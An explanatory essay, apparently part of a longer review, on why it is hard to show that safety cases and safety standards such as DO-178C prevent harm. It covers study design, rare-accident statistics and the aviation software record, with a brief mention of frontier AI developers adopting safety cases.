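# Why the effectiveness of safety assurance methods is so hard to measure

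## Safety cases, standards and the missing evidence that they prevent harm

A safety assurance method is any organised way of establishing that a dangerous system is safe enough to use. The aviation, rail, nuclear, offshore oil and medical device industries rely on such methods before they put a system into service, and often throughout its operation. The best-known forms are the safety case and conformance to a standard. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use and setting. A standard is a published set of activities that developers must carry out and evidence they must produce. Both are meant to prevent harm, but nobody has shown convincingly how much they prevent, or whether the same money and effort would prevent more if spent on something else.

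### What a safety case contains

*Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the few large assurance cases that outsiders can read. A safety case is an assurance case about safety, while other assurance cases concern security or, as here, damage to equipment. The published case covers the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the 27-kilometre particle accelerator at CERN, from its own beams. A stray beam can wreck the machine, so the system must remove the beam within 400 microseconds of a failure. Monitors around the ring take up to 80 microseconds to detect stray particles and alert a central unit, the interlock. The interlock then signals the extraction equipment, and that equipment needs at most 178 microseconds to remove the beam.

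One claim in the case is that the interlock passes on the order in less than 100 microseconds. This keeps the total within the limit of 400 microseconds, since 80 + 100 + 178 = 358. The engineers argue that the claim holds unless something blocks or delays the signal, and they list four ways that could happen. One is damage to the loop that carries the signal. As evidence on this point, they cite the design, in which a damaged loop carries no signal and the extraction equipment removes the beam when the signal stops. Damage to the loop therefore stops the machine unnecessarily but safely.

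Setting out the reasoning like this lets a reviewer challenge particular steps. She might doubt that there are only four ways to lose the signal, or notice that elsewhere the same paper allows the interlock up to 120 microseconds, which would bring the total to 378 microseconds, still under the limit. The complete case has 506 elements, including 146 claims and 70 items of evidence.

Sujan and Habli (2021), in *Safety cases for digital health innovations*, compare a safety case to the discussion section of a research paper, where researchers explain their evidence and its limits. The comparison fits the content of a safety case but misleads about its timing, because engineers should begin the safety case when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) insist in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Critics use the term "paper safety" for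 a safety case written to rubber-stamp decisions already made.

### How a standard differs, and what a regulator does with each

DO-178C, the aircraft software standard that the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, consists largely of objectives. One is to ensure, through reviews and analyses, that the software's high-level requirements satisfy the requirements of the whole system. Another concerns how much of the program's structure the tests exercise. The number of objectives depends on how severe the consequences of a software failure would be. Rushby (2017) counts 71 at Level A, the most demanding, 69 at Level B, 62 at Level C and 26 at Level D. At Level A, 33 of the 71 also require independence, meaning that someone other than the author of the work has to check it.

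Graydon and Holloway point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that no objective in DO-178C directly measures safety, or even the correctness of the software. A developer who meets all the objectives has reviewed, traced and tested in the expected ways, and the certifier infers from this that the software is fit to fly. The committee that wrote the standard recorded brief reasons for some objectives, but no overall argument that meeting all the objectives makes an aircraft safe. According to the NASA report *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, the main novelty of assurance cases is that they include an explicit argument.

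Standards and safety cases give the regulator different jobs. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts conformance to DO-178C as a way to show that software complies with the airworthiness regulations, so the certifier mainly checks whether the developer has met the standard's objectives or agreed on an acceptable alternative. In a safety case regime, the regulator sets a goal and the operator decides how to meet it. British operators, for example, must typically reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable", and may stop where the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. The operator argues in the safety case that it has met the goal, and the regulator judges whether the argument holds. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note in *Safety Cases* (2021) that new defence, nuclear and rail systems in the UK need a safety case before approval.

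In practice, safety cases and standards overlap. ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in cars, requires a safety case, and operators who write safety cases still follow whatever standards apply to them. A study comparing the two methods would therefore often be comparing groups that use both.

### The state of the evidence

Several industries adopted safety cases after disasters. Britain's nuclear industry did so in 1965, following the Windscale fire of 1957, and the offshore oil industry did so after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. Adoption straight after a disaster also biases before-and-after comparisons. According to Sujan and Habli, regulators and companies acted on face validity, assuming that safety cases were a good idea. This assumption is reasonable, since an engineer who has to write out why a system is safe may well find a gap in the reasons,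 but finding such gaps does not necessarily lead to fewer accidents.

Sujan and Habli find no conclusive evidence that safety cases prevent harm, and they give two reasons. Safety cases are used mainly in industries where the feared event is catastrophic and very rare, such as the loss of an aircraft, so the effect of a regulatory instrument is hard to detect in accident statistics. Practice also varies widely, and people who promote safety cases often do not say what benefit they expect or how it would come about. Some expect better risk assessment, while others expect a clearer explanation for outsiders or a sharper focus for inspectors. A study that looked for one of these benefits could easily miss another.

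Rare events are hard to study because there is too little exposure, the amount of operation in which an accident could have happened, measured in units such as flight hours or installation-years. Suppose researchers follow 50 offshore installations with safety cases and 50 without for ten years, giving 500 installation-years in each group. If a major accident happens once in 1,000 installation-years without a safety case and half as often with one, the researchers should expect 0.5 accidents in the group without safety cases and 0.25 in the group with them. If accidents occur independently, there is a 47 per cent chance that the researchers see none. The study's statistical power, the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, is close to zero, even though safety cases halve the accident rate in this invented example.

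Critics point out that accidents still happen in countries that require safety cases. Their usual example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The official review found serious weaknesses in how the responsible organisations had handled the aircraft's safety case, along with generally poor risk management. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* sums up the verdict on the safety case as "worthless". The crash is good evidence that a bad safety case can get past everyone responsible for catching it. It is much weaker evidence about how safety cases affect the accident rate, because that effect depends on what would have happened to the same systems without them. Researchers can never observe this and have to estimate it from some comparison.

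Graydon and Holloway find little compelling evidence that software safety standards work, and they also reject the argument that aviation's excellent safety record shows that they do. Their main worry is confounding. Careful developers might both conform to a standard and build safe software, so conformance and safety would be correlated even if the standard added nothing. No one has measured this correlation well, because standards go through several versions and some assessors are reputedly more lenient than others. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, adds that safety-critical software should be so good that checks after construction reveal no faults and the software never fails in service. If developers reach that level, researchers have no fall in faults or failures to measure.

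Rarity does not fully explain the lack of evidence, since adverse events in health care are frequent enough for statistical analysis. In 2010, after a large number of reported incidents, the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance recommending an assurance case for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream. It finalized the guidance in 2014. By 2021, Sujan and Habli report, nobody had evaluated what had happened to the rate of adverse events.

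The lack of evidence does not show that safety cases are useless. Habli and colleagues call the evidence base poor, but observe that researchers have not established the effectiveness of most other safety activities either. They also think it very unlikely that a safety case has no effect at all, since it at least takes money that an organisation could have spent on other safety work. They find it more useful to ask whether safety cases are better than the alternatives, and if so where, when and how. Effectiveness in this sense is how much a method changes harm, or another stated outcome, compared with a named alternative.

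### What recent work adds

Publications from 2025 and 2026 do not change this position. The collider study is the most substantial attempt to measure usefulness. Three engineers from a firm that specialises in assurance cases and a doctoral student built the case from public documents, with a total effort of 91.9 working days. They recorded 105 doubts about the protection system, which three senior CERN experts then reviewed. Ten of the doubts proved relevant but were not covered in detail in the public documents, which Viger and colleagues take as a sign that the method is useful.

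This result is useful, but it does not measure harm. The study counted doubts, and the public documents may leave out things that CERN's engineers know. The paper also reports that the team found 102 of 108 relevant doubts, or 94 per cent. The 108 include only doubts that the team or the reviewers thought of, so a danger they all overlooked could not lower the score. Comparison with other methods was outside the study's scope, so we cannot tell whether 92 days of some other analysis would have found more. Research on security assurance cases has a related weakness. The thesis *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) reports that researchers mostly create and validate the cases themselves, with little involvement from industry.

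Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to refer to safety cases in their safety policies. As Feakins and colleagues reconstruct it, the reasoning is that safety-critical industries use safety cases and their techniques should carry over, so AI developers should use them too. This reasoning again relies on face validity. The paper disputes whether AI developers have really adopted the older techniques and contains no new data on outcomes. The post *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes Buhl and colleagues, who are proponents of safety cases. They acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of efficacy but say that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented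 controls corresponded to real-world outcomes.

The evidence is somewhat more favourable for a related method, the safety management system, which covers leadership, risk management, monitoring and training across a whole organisation. In *Implementation of safety management systems (SMS) in healthcare*, de Bell, Zhelev and colleagues (2026) cite a 2012 systematic review of aviation, shipping and rail that credited such systems with safety improvements, including lower accident rates. Their own review of 53 publications on health care in five countries reached no firm conclusion about impact, because most of the publications were not evaluations. In the Netherlands, the only one of the five countries with an explicit safety management system programme, some aspects of hospital safety improved, though results varied considerably. The 2012 finding is at best indirect support for safety cases.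 A safety management system contains much that a safety case does not, and a lower accident rate could come from any part of it, or from the sort of organisation that adopts one.

### The questions a study has to answer

Measuring the effect of a safety assurance method raises the following questions, and each answer limits the choices for the next.

1. What would it mean for the method to work, and compared with which alternative?
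2. What should researchers count, given that catastrophic accidents are so rare?
3. What would have happened to the same systems without the method?
4. How much of any difference comes from the method, and how much from the safety culture of the organisations that adopt it, meaning the shared habits and priorities that determine how they treat risk in daily work?
5. Can researchers obtain real safety cases, and can reviewers agree on which of them are good?
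6. Does the method reveal flaws that researchers have planted in a system or an argument on purpose?
7. What can researchers learn by following real projects in working organisations, and what stands in the way of such studies?

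## Deciding what it would mean for the method to work

A study can test a claim only if some possible result would contradict it, and the documents that set out safety assurance methods seldom contain such claims. ISO 26262, the car electronics standard, offers "guidance to help avoid" the risks of failing components. Graydon and Holloway ask what it means to help avoid a risk. A manufacturer whose cars crash can always say that more would have crashed without the guidance, so no accident record could disprove the claim that it helped. Graydon and Holloway concede that it may be unfair to expect more from a consensus document for a whole supply chain. Researchers still need a testable definition of "work", and the field has not agreed on one.

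### Four meanings of "work"

Graydon and Holloway sort the definitions proposed at a 2014 workshop into four groups. The participants had software standards in mind, but the definitions also fit safety cases.

The most ambitious definition is that a method works if it reduces the uncertainty in a claim about a system's behaviour or safety and keeps the remaining uncertainty within bounds. Under this definition, each requirement of a standard filters out faults. Reviews catch some, tests catch others, and the certifier judges whether the faults that slip through could expose the public to too much risk. This definition is the closest to the decision a regulator has to make, and Graydon and Holloway think many people have it in mind when they say a standard works. They also think nobody yet knows enough to say whether any standard meets it.

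Researchers cannot observe remaining uncertainty, but McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, proposes an indirect test. Many standards have levels that demand more work where a failure would be worse. If such a standard works, its higher levels should remove more uncertainty than its lower ones. Researchers can write out the argument behind each level, list the doubts that remain, and compare the lists. McDermid suggests starting with an expert review on paper, then running an artificial experiment, perhaps with students, and finally using data from real company projects. He suspects that some standards would fail, possibly including the European railway software standard EN 50128. A standard that passed would have its levels in the right order, but even the highest might leave too much doubt.

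Other researchers try to quantify confidence in a safety case. NASA (2016) found little evidence that these calculations are trustworthy. Practitioners seem to share this doubt. The 19 interviewed by Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) mostly rely on peer review, checklists and a deliberate search for reasons a claim might be false.

A more modest definition is that a method works if developers who use it make fewer mistakes of specified kinds, or catch more of them. Researchers can choose these kinds from past accidents. For example, if several systems have responded too late and the next version of a standard adds a requirement about response times, researchers can count late responses in systems built to that version. But the mistakes behind past accidents may not be relevant to newer software. A rule against backward jumps may have prevented errors in assembly language, where programmers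 write instructions close to those the processor executes, but it does not apply to software in most modern languages. A new requirement may also cause problems that researchers are not counting.

Some workshop participants thought that standards work through people's competence. Developers may learn good practice from a standard, or the effort of conforming may keep incompetent firms out of the market. Several participants believed that the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without the standards. If they are right, a study of the best teams would find no effect. An effect on firms that stayed out of the market would be even harder to find, because those firms leave no systems to examine.

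The last definition treats the method as a tool for certifiers. Even if the standard is vague, an assessor who can recognise a safer design can insist on it by withholding approval. Researchers would count the design changes that assessors obtained. They should expect different results under a weak regulator, because on this definition the standard works only through the assessor's authority.

A method can succeed by one of these definitions and fail by another. For instance, an ambiguous standard might do little to bound uncertainty but still help a skilled certifier. Researchers therefore have to choose their definition before they collect data.

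### Correct software and safe software

They also have to decide whether they mean correctness or safety. Software is correct if it meets its requirements, but it can still contribute to an accident if those requirements are wrong. DO-178C deals mainly with correctness. Engineers derive the software requirements from a safety analysis of the aircraft and its systems, which follows separate guidance, ARP4754A. ISO 26262 covers hazard analysis, but only for failures of individual electrical and electronic items. It applies to an electronic stability control system if the manufacturer fits one, but it doesn't cover the decision whether to fit one, which may matter more for safety.

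Whether DO-178C counts as effective depends on which failures it is expected to prevent. Rushby (2016) reports that faulty implementation of software has caused no aircraft incidents, while faults in software requirements have caused several. A researcher who looked only for implementation faults would therefore judge the standard a success. Counting every incident involving software would reveal failures, and the researcher would have to decide whether to blame DO-178C or the system safety guidance that engineers use with it. Graydon and Holloway suggest studying combinations of standards for this reason.

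### The text, its application, or the recipe

Researchers can examine the text of a standard, how companies apply it, or the particular combination of techniques a company uses to conform to it. Graydon and Holloway call such a combination a recipe.

The text is the easiest to study because anyone can buy it, it raises no confidentiality problems, and one person can review it alone. In *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, Graydon and Kelly (2013) reviewed the text of the Common Criteria, an international standard for information technology security. They wrote out the standard's implicit argument, from the evidence it requires to the conclusion that a product is adequately secure, and kept any vagueness or gaps they found in the text. They then searched the argument for hidden assumptions, fallacies and missing evidence, and checked each problem against the text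 to see whether they had misread it. They found 121 issues, although others had already reviewed and revised the standard several times. Some concerned wording, while others concerned evidence that the standard did not require but that would have raised confidence substantially. An FAA report describes a NASA project that wrote out the implicit argument of DO-178C in a similar way.

None of this establishes how many insecure products passed evaluation, because competent evaluators may make up for gaps in a standard and careless ones may misapply a good one. The wider a standard's scope, the less its wording determines practice. One British defence standard, for example, covers everything from soldiers' personal equipment to aircraft carriers.

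Studying a standard as companies apply it takes into account differences in how they apply it. Researchers might compare fault records or accident reports from projects that followed different standards. These records should reflect a standard's effects on safety however they arise, including effects that nobody anticipated. But private firms hold most of the records and may fear that competitors or litigants would use them. Differences in how firms apply a standard also make its effect harder to see, and records of older projects may be of little help in judging its effect on new kinds of system.

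A study of a recipe might look at projects whose developers review the requirements, write the code in SPARK, a programming language designed for proving that code is correct, and test to a specified level of coverage. The results apply to some degree wherever engineers use the same techniques, whichever standard they follow. But researchers cannot tell from such a study how much the standard or the certifier added. If developers work more carefully because they expect an outside audit, a company that uses the same recipe and checks its own work should expect worse results.

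The best choice depends on who will use the answer. A committee revising a standard can act on defects in the text, and an engineer choosing techniques needs to know about recipes. A regulator deciding whether to make a method compulsory needs to know what happens when real companies apply it, which is the hardest of the three to study.

### Seven claims about assurance cases

*Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2017) draws on publications and interviews to identify seven claims that people who promote assurance cases have made. Habli and colleagues consider these claims too coarse to study easily as they stand. The table shows what researchers could do with each.

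| Claim | Could a study test it? |
|---|---|
| Assurance cases are successful where suitable | Only if researchers define "suitable" in advance. Otherwise defenders can dismiss any failure as an unsuitable use. |
| They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone | Yes. Two groups of teams analyse the same system for the same number of hours, and researchers compare the hazards they cover. |
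| They allocate responsibility better than earlier practice | Yes. Researchers ask staff separately who is responsible for each safety measure, and see how often the answers agree. |
| They organise information more effectively | Yes, and fairly cheaply. Reviewers answer questions from the same evidence in two formats, and researchers record time and errors. |
| They address modern certification challenges | Not until someone names the challenges and says what would count as meeting them. |
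| They offer an efficient path to certification | Yes, by counting hours and months to approval. Lenient approval is also quick, so researchers would have to check the quality of the decisions. |
| They offer a practical, robust way to establish due diligence | In part. Lawyers and inspectors can say what they would accept, but their answers would not concern harm. |

No claim on the list mentions accidents or injuries. If an experiment showed that assurance cases organise information better, researchers would still have to find out whether better-informed reviewers stop more dangerous systems. Habli and colleagues also wonder whether assurance cases can do all these things at once. For example, an argument comprehensive enough to cover every hazard might be too long to make certification efficient.

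### Graydon's template and what it omits

Graydon (2020), in *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases*, breaks such claims into smaller hypotheses. Habli and colleagues quote the general form:

*Form of argument* produces more or better *kind of value* for *actor* than *alternative*.

Filled in, it might read: "An argument in a diagram produces more accurate detection of missing evidence for regulators than the same argument in prose." This is far better than "safety cases work" because it names an alternative and says who benefits. The answer may differ between readers. Graydon warned in an earlier paper, *Formal Assurance Arguments*, that writing safety arguments in formal logic might limit their audience. A logician could then find errors more easily, while the engineers who know the system could stop reading.

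Habli and colleagues object that the template leaves out the type of system and the context in which people develop it. They illustrate this with rule-based software for wheel brakes on a piloted airliner and software that lets an unmanned aircraft taxi by itself. Engineers have long experience with brakes, so a clearer and more rigorous argument might add very little. For autonomous taxiing, the same effort might prevent accidents. A study that pooled the two systems would report an average effect that was inaccurate for each.

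Adding "for this kind of system, in this setting" easily repairs the wording, but the design of the study is harder to fix. Researchers would ideally have the same system developed twice, once with each method, but senior managers are unlikely to pay for that. Habli and colleagues add that holding the setting constant might defeat the purpose, because how a safety case interacts with its setting is part of what researchers want to understand. They recommend describing the setting in detail and saying in advance how it should affect the result.

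### Process theories and a logic model

Habli and colleagues also complain that Graydon's hypotheses do not form a coherent whole. Each is a variance theory, a statement that one thing changes with another, such as reviewers' accuracy with the format of the argument. They want researchers to work with process theories as well, which explain the steps by which a method changes what people do and so reduces harm. Studies of safety cases are expensive, so researchers can run only a few, and a process theory helps them find the step most worth testing. They could manage without process theories if they could run large numbers of experiments.

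Process theories also help in judging whether a method will keep working. In *Interpretation of Assurance Case Arguments*, Rushby admits that "we don't really know why DO-178C works" and concludes that it is hard to predict what will happen as aircraft become more autonomous and development methods change. A company might drop a review that seems pointless and discover too late that it was preventing accidents.

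Habli and colleagues give hypothetical examples of how a study could revise a process theory. The study might add a condition, such as that safety cases help only when developers expect the regulator to examine them rigorously. It might remove a step if researchers searched several organisations and never found an incident that led anyone to change the overall structure of a safety case. Or it might show that the contradictions safety case writers find change designers' minds mainly when the designers respect those writers. A company could act on any of these findings.

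To plan a study, they draw a logic model, a diagram of the supposed causes and effects that lead from an activity to its long-term outcome. Their example concerns airborne software, and the goal is to justify that the software performs its intended function with a given level of confidence in safety. Safety, software and systems engineers take part, along with independent assessors. They can choose among three approaches:

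- They write a software safety case with an explicit argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams, using a commercial tool.
- They keep a detailed hazard log, a table that shows that every risk is low or tolerable.
- They produce the documents that DO-178C requires, including a summary in ordinary prose of what they have done.

The hazard log and the DO-178C documents leave the safety argument implicit. Neither is a safety case, but either might produce the same benefit, so it is fair to compare them with one. The supposed benefit comes in two steps. Engineers first gain a better understanding of how software failures contribute to hazards, and better control over them. Then, over five years of operation, the software causes fewer safety events. Habli and colleagues would measure understanding and control through surveys, interviews and observation,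 and count safety events from reports issued during those five years. They also list conditions that might strengthen or weaken these effects, such as the novelty of the system, the strictness of the regulations and the independence of safety staff from developers.

The model helps researchers find where a method could fail. If understanding improved but safety events did not become rarer, researchers would look at the steps in between, where managers might have ignored what the engineers had learned. The model would be harder to apply to real projects than it looks in the diagram, because standards and safety cases overlap. A group that writes a safety case on top of its DO-178C documents has also done more work, so researchers need to account for the extra hours.

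### A theory on which safety cases do harm

Researchers tend to test theories they already believe, so Habli and colleagues recommend comparing several rival theories, including some that are quite negative about safety cases. They would give priority to theories that many people hold, or that would seriously undermine trust in safety cases if true. The best-known negative theory comes from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises her objection that engineers who write a safety case start by presuming the system is safe enough, then look for supporting evidence and tend to ignore contrary evidence (confirmation bias). If they write the case after development has ended, they are under more pressure to show that the system is safe, and their work comes too late to influence the design.

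A complete process theory would also have to explain how the bias leads to harm. The finished document might reassure managers and regulators, who then approve a system they would otherwise have questioned. If so, a safety case could increase the number of accidents even if it cost nothing to produce.

The Nimrod accident fits both the negative theory and a favourable one. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, as critics can point out. But he also concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if people had prepared the safety case with proper skill, care and attention, so defenders can cite him too. One crash cannot settle the disagreement, and defenders must say what makes a safety case good before they know whether an accident followed. Otherwise they could blame any accident on a poor safety case, and no accident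 would count against their theory, which is also the defect in the claim that assurance cases are "successful where suitable".

Hawkins accepts that engineers often use safety cases badly, but thinks a better process can correct this. In his example, engineers start with the claim that an insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use, and treat it as a proposal to examine. They divide it into claims about the hazards of low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Before adding more detail, they must look for challenges to these claims. A challenge may be evidence that a claim is false, such as a record of a failure the engineers had called impossible. It may also show that the evidence doesn't support a claim, even if the claim could still be true. The engineers deal with the challenges and repeat the process at the next level of detail. Independent reviewers later examine the result.

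This is a good answer to the view that a safety case must begin and end by assuming safety. But the bias may remain, since engineers may be poor at finding reasons to doubt claims they wrote. The pump example only illustrates the method, and Habli and colleagues warn that an illustration can explain a method without showing that it would work in industry.

The disagreement can be tested. If writing a safety case exposes gaps, engineers who write one should identify more of the hazards in a design than engineers who have spent the same time on another kind of analysis. If confirmation bias is the stronger influence, they should identify fewer, and perhaps feel more confident about the design. Asking engineers whether they now understand the system better would not distinguish between the two theories, because biased engineers would also say yes. A study that followed the logic model would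 therefore need a test of understanding whose answers the researchers already knew, in addition to surveys and interviews.

### Why "nothing" is the wrong alternative

The simplest hypothesis to test would be that safety cases make no difference compared with having no safety assurance method at all, but hardly anyone chooses between those two options. A regulator who does not ask for a safety case will usually ask for conformance to a standard, and a company that does not write a safety case can spend the money on more testing.

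How effective a method appears depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a design contains 20 dangerous faults, and a company has 1,000 hours of engineers' time available. The engineers would find 6 of the faults by writing a safety case, or 9 by doing further hazard analysis. The safety case is better than doing nothing, but it leaves 3 more faults than the hazard analysis would. Only the comparison with hazard analysis helps the company decide how to use the hours.

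The size of the effect matters as much as its direction. Suppose the engineers could write the same safety case in 500 hours and still find 6 faults. If they spent the other 500 hours on hazard analysis and found faults at the same rate as before, they would find 4 or 5 more, provided that the two methods did not find the same ones. Using both methods would then find 10 or 11 faults, compared with 9 for hazard analysis alone. Graydon and Holloway make the general point that a study that shows which method works better, but not by how much, cannot support a decision about cost-effectiveness.

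Habli and colleagues reject the hypothesis that safety cases do nothing, partly because of the cost and partly because the work probably changes engineers' ideas of good safety practice. They allow one exception, where the people writing the safety case are so isolated that those developing or operating the system never see it. But their argument is about effects inside an organisation, and a safety case could change how engineers work without changing the number of accidents. Researchers can therefore still test whether two methods lead to the same amount of harm, as long as both are methods someone might actually choose.

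### From a slogan to a hypothesis

Take the slogan "safety cases make aircraft software safer". A regulator deciding whether to require safety cases needs to know what happens when companies use them, so the researchers study the method in practice. They choose safety, rather than correctness, as the goal. Their population is projects that develop autonomous taxiing software for unmanned aircraft, where Habli and colleagues think a rigorous argument might be worthwhile. A result from these projects would not automatically apply to wheel brakes.

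The alternative has to be realistic and equally expensive. All the projects meet the same DO-178C objectives and receive the same additional budget of engineers' hours. Some spend the additional hours on a software safety case, and the others on further hazard analysis. The outcome is the number of safety events caused by the software per 10,000 taxi movements, under a definition of "safety event" that the researchers fix beforehand. The time span is the first five years of operation, as in the logic model. The researchers also name the smallest improvement that would justify a new rule, here one quarter. The slogan becomes:

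*Among projects that develop autonomous taxiing software for unmanned aircraft, those that spend the additional hours on a safety case will have at least 25 per cent fewer software-caused safety events per 10,000 taxi movements, over their first five years of operation, than those that spend the same hours on further hazard analysis.*

Now the results can contradict the claim, and the researchers can work out how much data they need. Suppose projects with further hazard analysis have 4 events per 10,000 movements, and the hypothesis is that projects with safety cases have at most 3. If each group completes 100,000 movements in five years, the researchers should expect 40 events in the first group and 30 in the second. If events occur independently, the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about √(40 + 30), or 8.4, so a difference of 10 could easily arise by chance.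 With 1,000,000 movements in each group, the expected counts are 400 and 300, and the difference of 100 is nearly four times its standard deviation of about 26.

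## Choosing what to count when catastrophic accidents are rare

Researchers studying taxiing software can collect hundreds of safety events within a few years because such events are fairly frequent. Most safety cases exist to prevent much rarer events, such as the loss of an airliner or an explosion on an oil platform. Before choosing an outcome to measure, researchers should work out how much operation they would have to observe to see enough of these accidents. It is often too much to observe, so they have to count something more frequent and ask whether changes in it reflect changes in harm.

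### How much a clean record shows

Suppose a type of aircraft flies n hours without a catastrophic software failure. If such failures occur independently and at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none is e^(−λn), which falls to 5 per cent when λn reaches about 3. If the rate were above 3/n, the chance of at least one failure would have been more than 95 per cent, so statisticians treat 3/n as a 95 per cent upper bound on the rate. After 3,000 hours without a failure, for example, the bound is 1 failure in 1,000 hours.

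Aviation's targets are far lower. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the most commonly quoted target for civil airliners, fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Supporting that target would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. The target is reasonable, since it gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 0.1 probability of at least one such failure in 30 years. But the fleet would fly only about 100 million hours in that time, so even a working life with no failures would provide only one thirtieth of the hours needed.

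Ground testing takes too long to measure very low failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Engineers testing 10,000 units at once would still wait 114 years, on average, for the first failure, and one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

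Engineers can speed up the testing of a system that receives inputs slowly. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.32 years. A digital flight control system already receives 10 or more inputs a second, so testing it this way saves no time. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that faster computers have since made very extensive simulated testing feasible. Other doubts then become more important, such as those about the reliability of the test equipment and the correctness of the program that checks the answers.

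In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini also consider how long software that has run for t₀ hours without failure is likely to keep running. If the analyst starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability of another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half. For even odds of another billion, the analyst must already have observed a billion. To be more confident than this, she must believe beforehand that the software is very good, and she would usually base that belief on how its developers built and checked it.

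A similar formula applies to development methods. Suppose a method has produced n systems, all of which met their ultra-low failure rates, and the analyst started with no opinion about the method's success rate. Her expected probability that the next system will also succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 10 successes this is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that it will not. The method would need 998 successes in a row to bring that chance down to 1 in 1,000. Confirming each success from operation would take billions of hours.

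The units in the 3/n rule are easy to get wrong. Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, covered 7.14 million miles without a death, for which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives an upper bound of roughly 0.42 deaths per 100 million miles. But three divided by 7.14 million is 0.42 per million miles, or 42 per 100 million, a hundred times higher. The published bound would require 714 million miles without a death.

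### How many accidents a comparison needs

To show that one group is safer, researchers need enough accidents in the other. They conventionally want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The expected difference between the two accident counts must then be 2.8 times its standard deviation. The limit on false alarms accounts for 1.96 of this, and the 80 per cent chance of detection accounts for 0.84.

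If researchers expect m accidents without the method and half as many with it, over the same exposure, the expected difference is m/2 and its standard deviation is about √(m + m/2), or √(1.5m). Setting m/2 equal to 2.8 × √(1.5m) gives m ≈ 47, so the researchers need enough exposure to expect about 47 accidents without the method and 23 with it. Detecting a smaller effect requires many more accidents. The table assumes that oil platforms have one major accident per 1,000 installation-years without the method.

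| Reduction in accidents | Expected without the method | Expected with it | Installation-years in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 47 | 23 | 47,000 |
| One quarter | 220 | 165 | 220,000 |
| One tenth | 1,490 | 1,340 | 1,490,000 |

With 50 platforms in each group, the researchers would need 940 years to detect a halving of the catastrophic accident rate. They would need a little over nine years if they instead counted an event that happens once in ten platform-years. A trial of the taxiing software would need about 550,000 movements in each group to detect the hypothesised one-quarter reduction from 4 events per 10,000 movements.

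These figures assume independent accidents. Accidents can cluster, for instance when several aircraft share a design fault. If the variance of the counts is twice their mean, each group needs twice as much exposure.

Researchers need less exposure when they compare their group with a very large population whose accident rate is well known. Random variation then affects only one of the two counts, and they can detect a halving of the accident rate once the known rate predicts about 26 accidents. For example, Waymo's driverless cars had 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed over 71.1 million miles, compared with a human rate of 1.649 per million miles. Once the human data cover more than 100 million miles, adding more barely narrows the confidence interval.

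The unit of exposure can also change the result. Littlewood and Strigini point out that safety-related failures of flight controls are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour. Suppose one airline flies 10-hour routes and another flies 1-hour routes, and each has one accident per million flights. A rate per hour makes the short-haul airline appear ten times as dangerous.

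### The clean record of aircraft software

DO-178B, the 1992 predecessor of DO-178C, has the best-known clean record of any software safety standard. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, observed that over 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had attributed the loss of one in passenger service to a software failure. He found this comforting but surprising, because even Level A software has many defects.

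A long record without accidents caused by software does limit how high the failure rate can be. By 2014, the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights. If no software failure destroyed any of these aircraft, the upper bound is 3 in 62 million, or about 5 losses per 100 million flights. But this bound covers the software, the pilots and all the other safeguards together. Daniels describes a Boeing 777 that went out of control for a time after a unit supplying air and motion data failed. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally, so the event did not count as a loss. Daniels also worries that crews are becoming less able to cope with automation failures. If he is right, accidents could become more frequent even if the software got no worse.

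The record also depends on whether people count unsafe requirements as software failures. Such requirements led to most of the incidents in a compendium by Peter Ladkin that Daniels cites, including a Lufthansa A320's runway overrun at Warsaw.

The Boeing 737 MAX accidents show why this choice of definition matters. Two of these airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight control software responded to false sensor readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down. A defender of DO-178B can fairly argue that the software met its requirements and that the requirements were at fault. But this defends only the claim that the standard produces correct software, which gives passengers little assurance that the aircraft is safe. Counting both crashes gives two events instead of none and raises the 95 per cent upper bound on the accident rate from 3/n to about 6.3/n. This calculation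 treats the crashes as independent, although the two aircraft shared a design.

### Software that may have no faults at all

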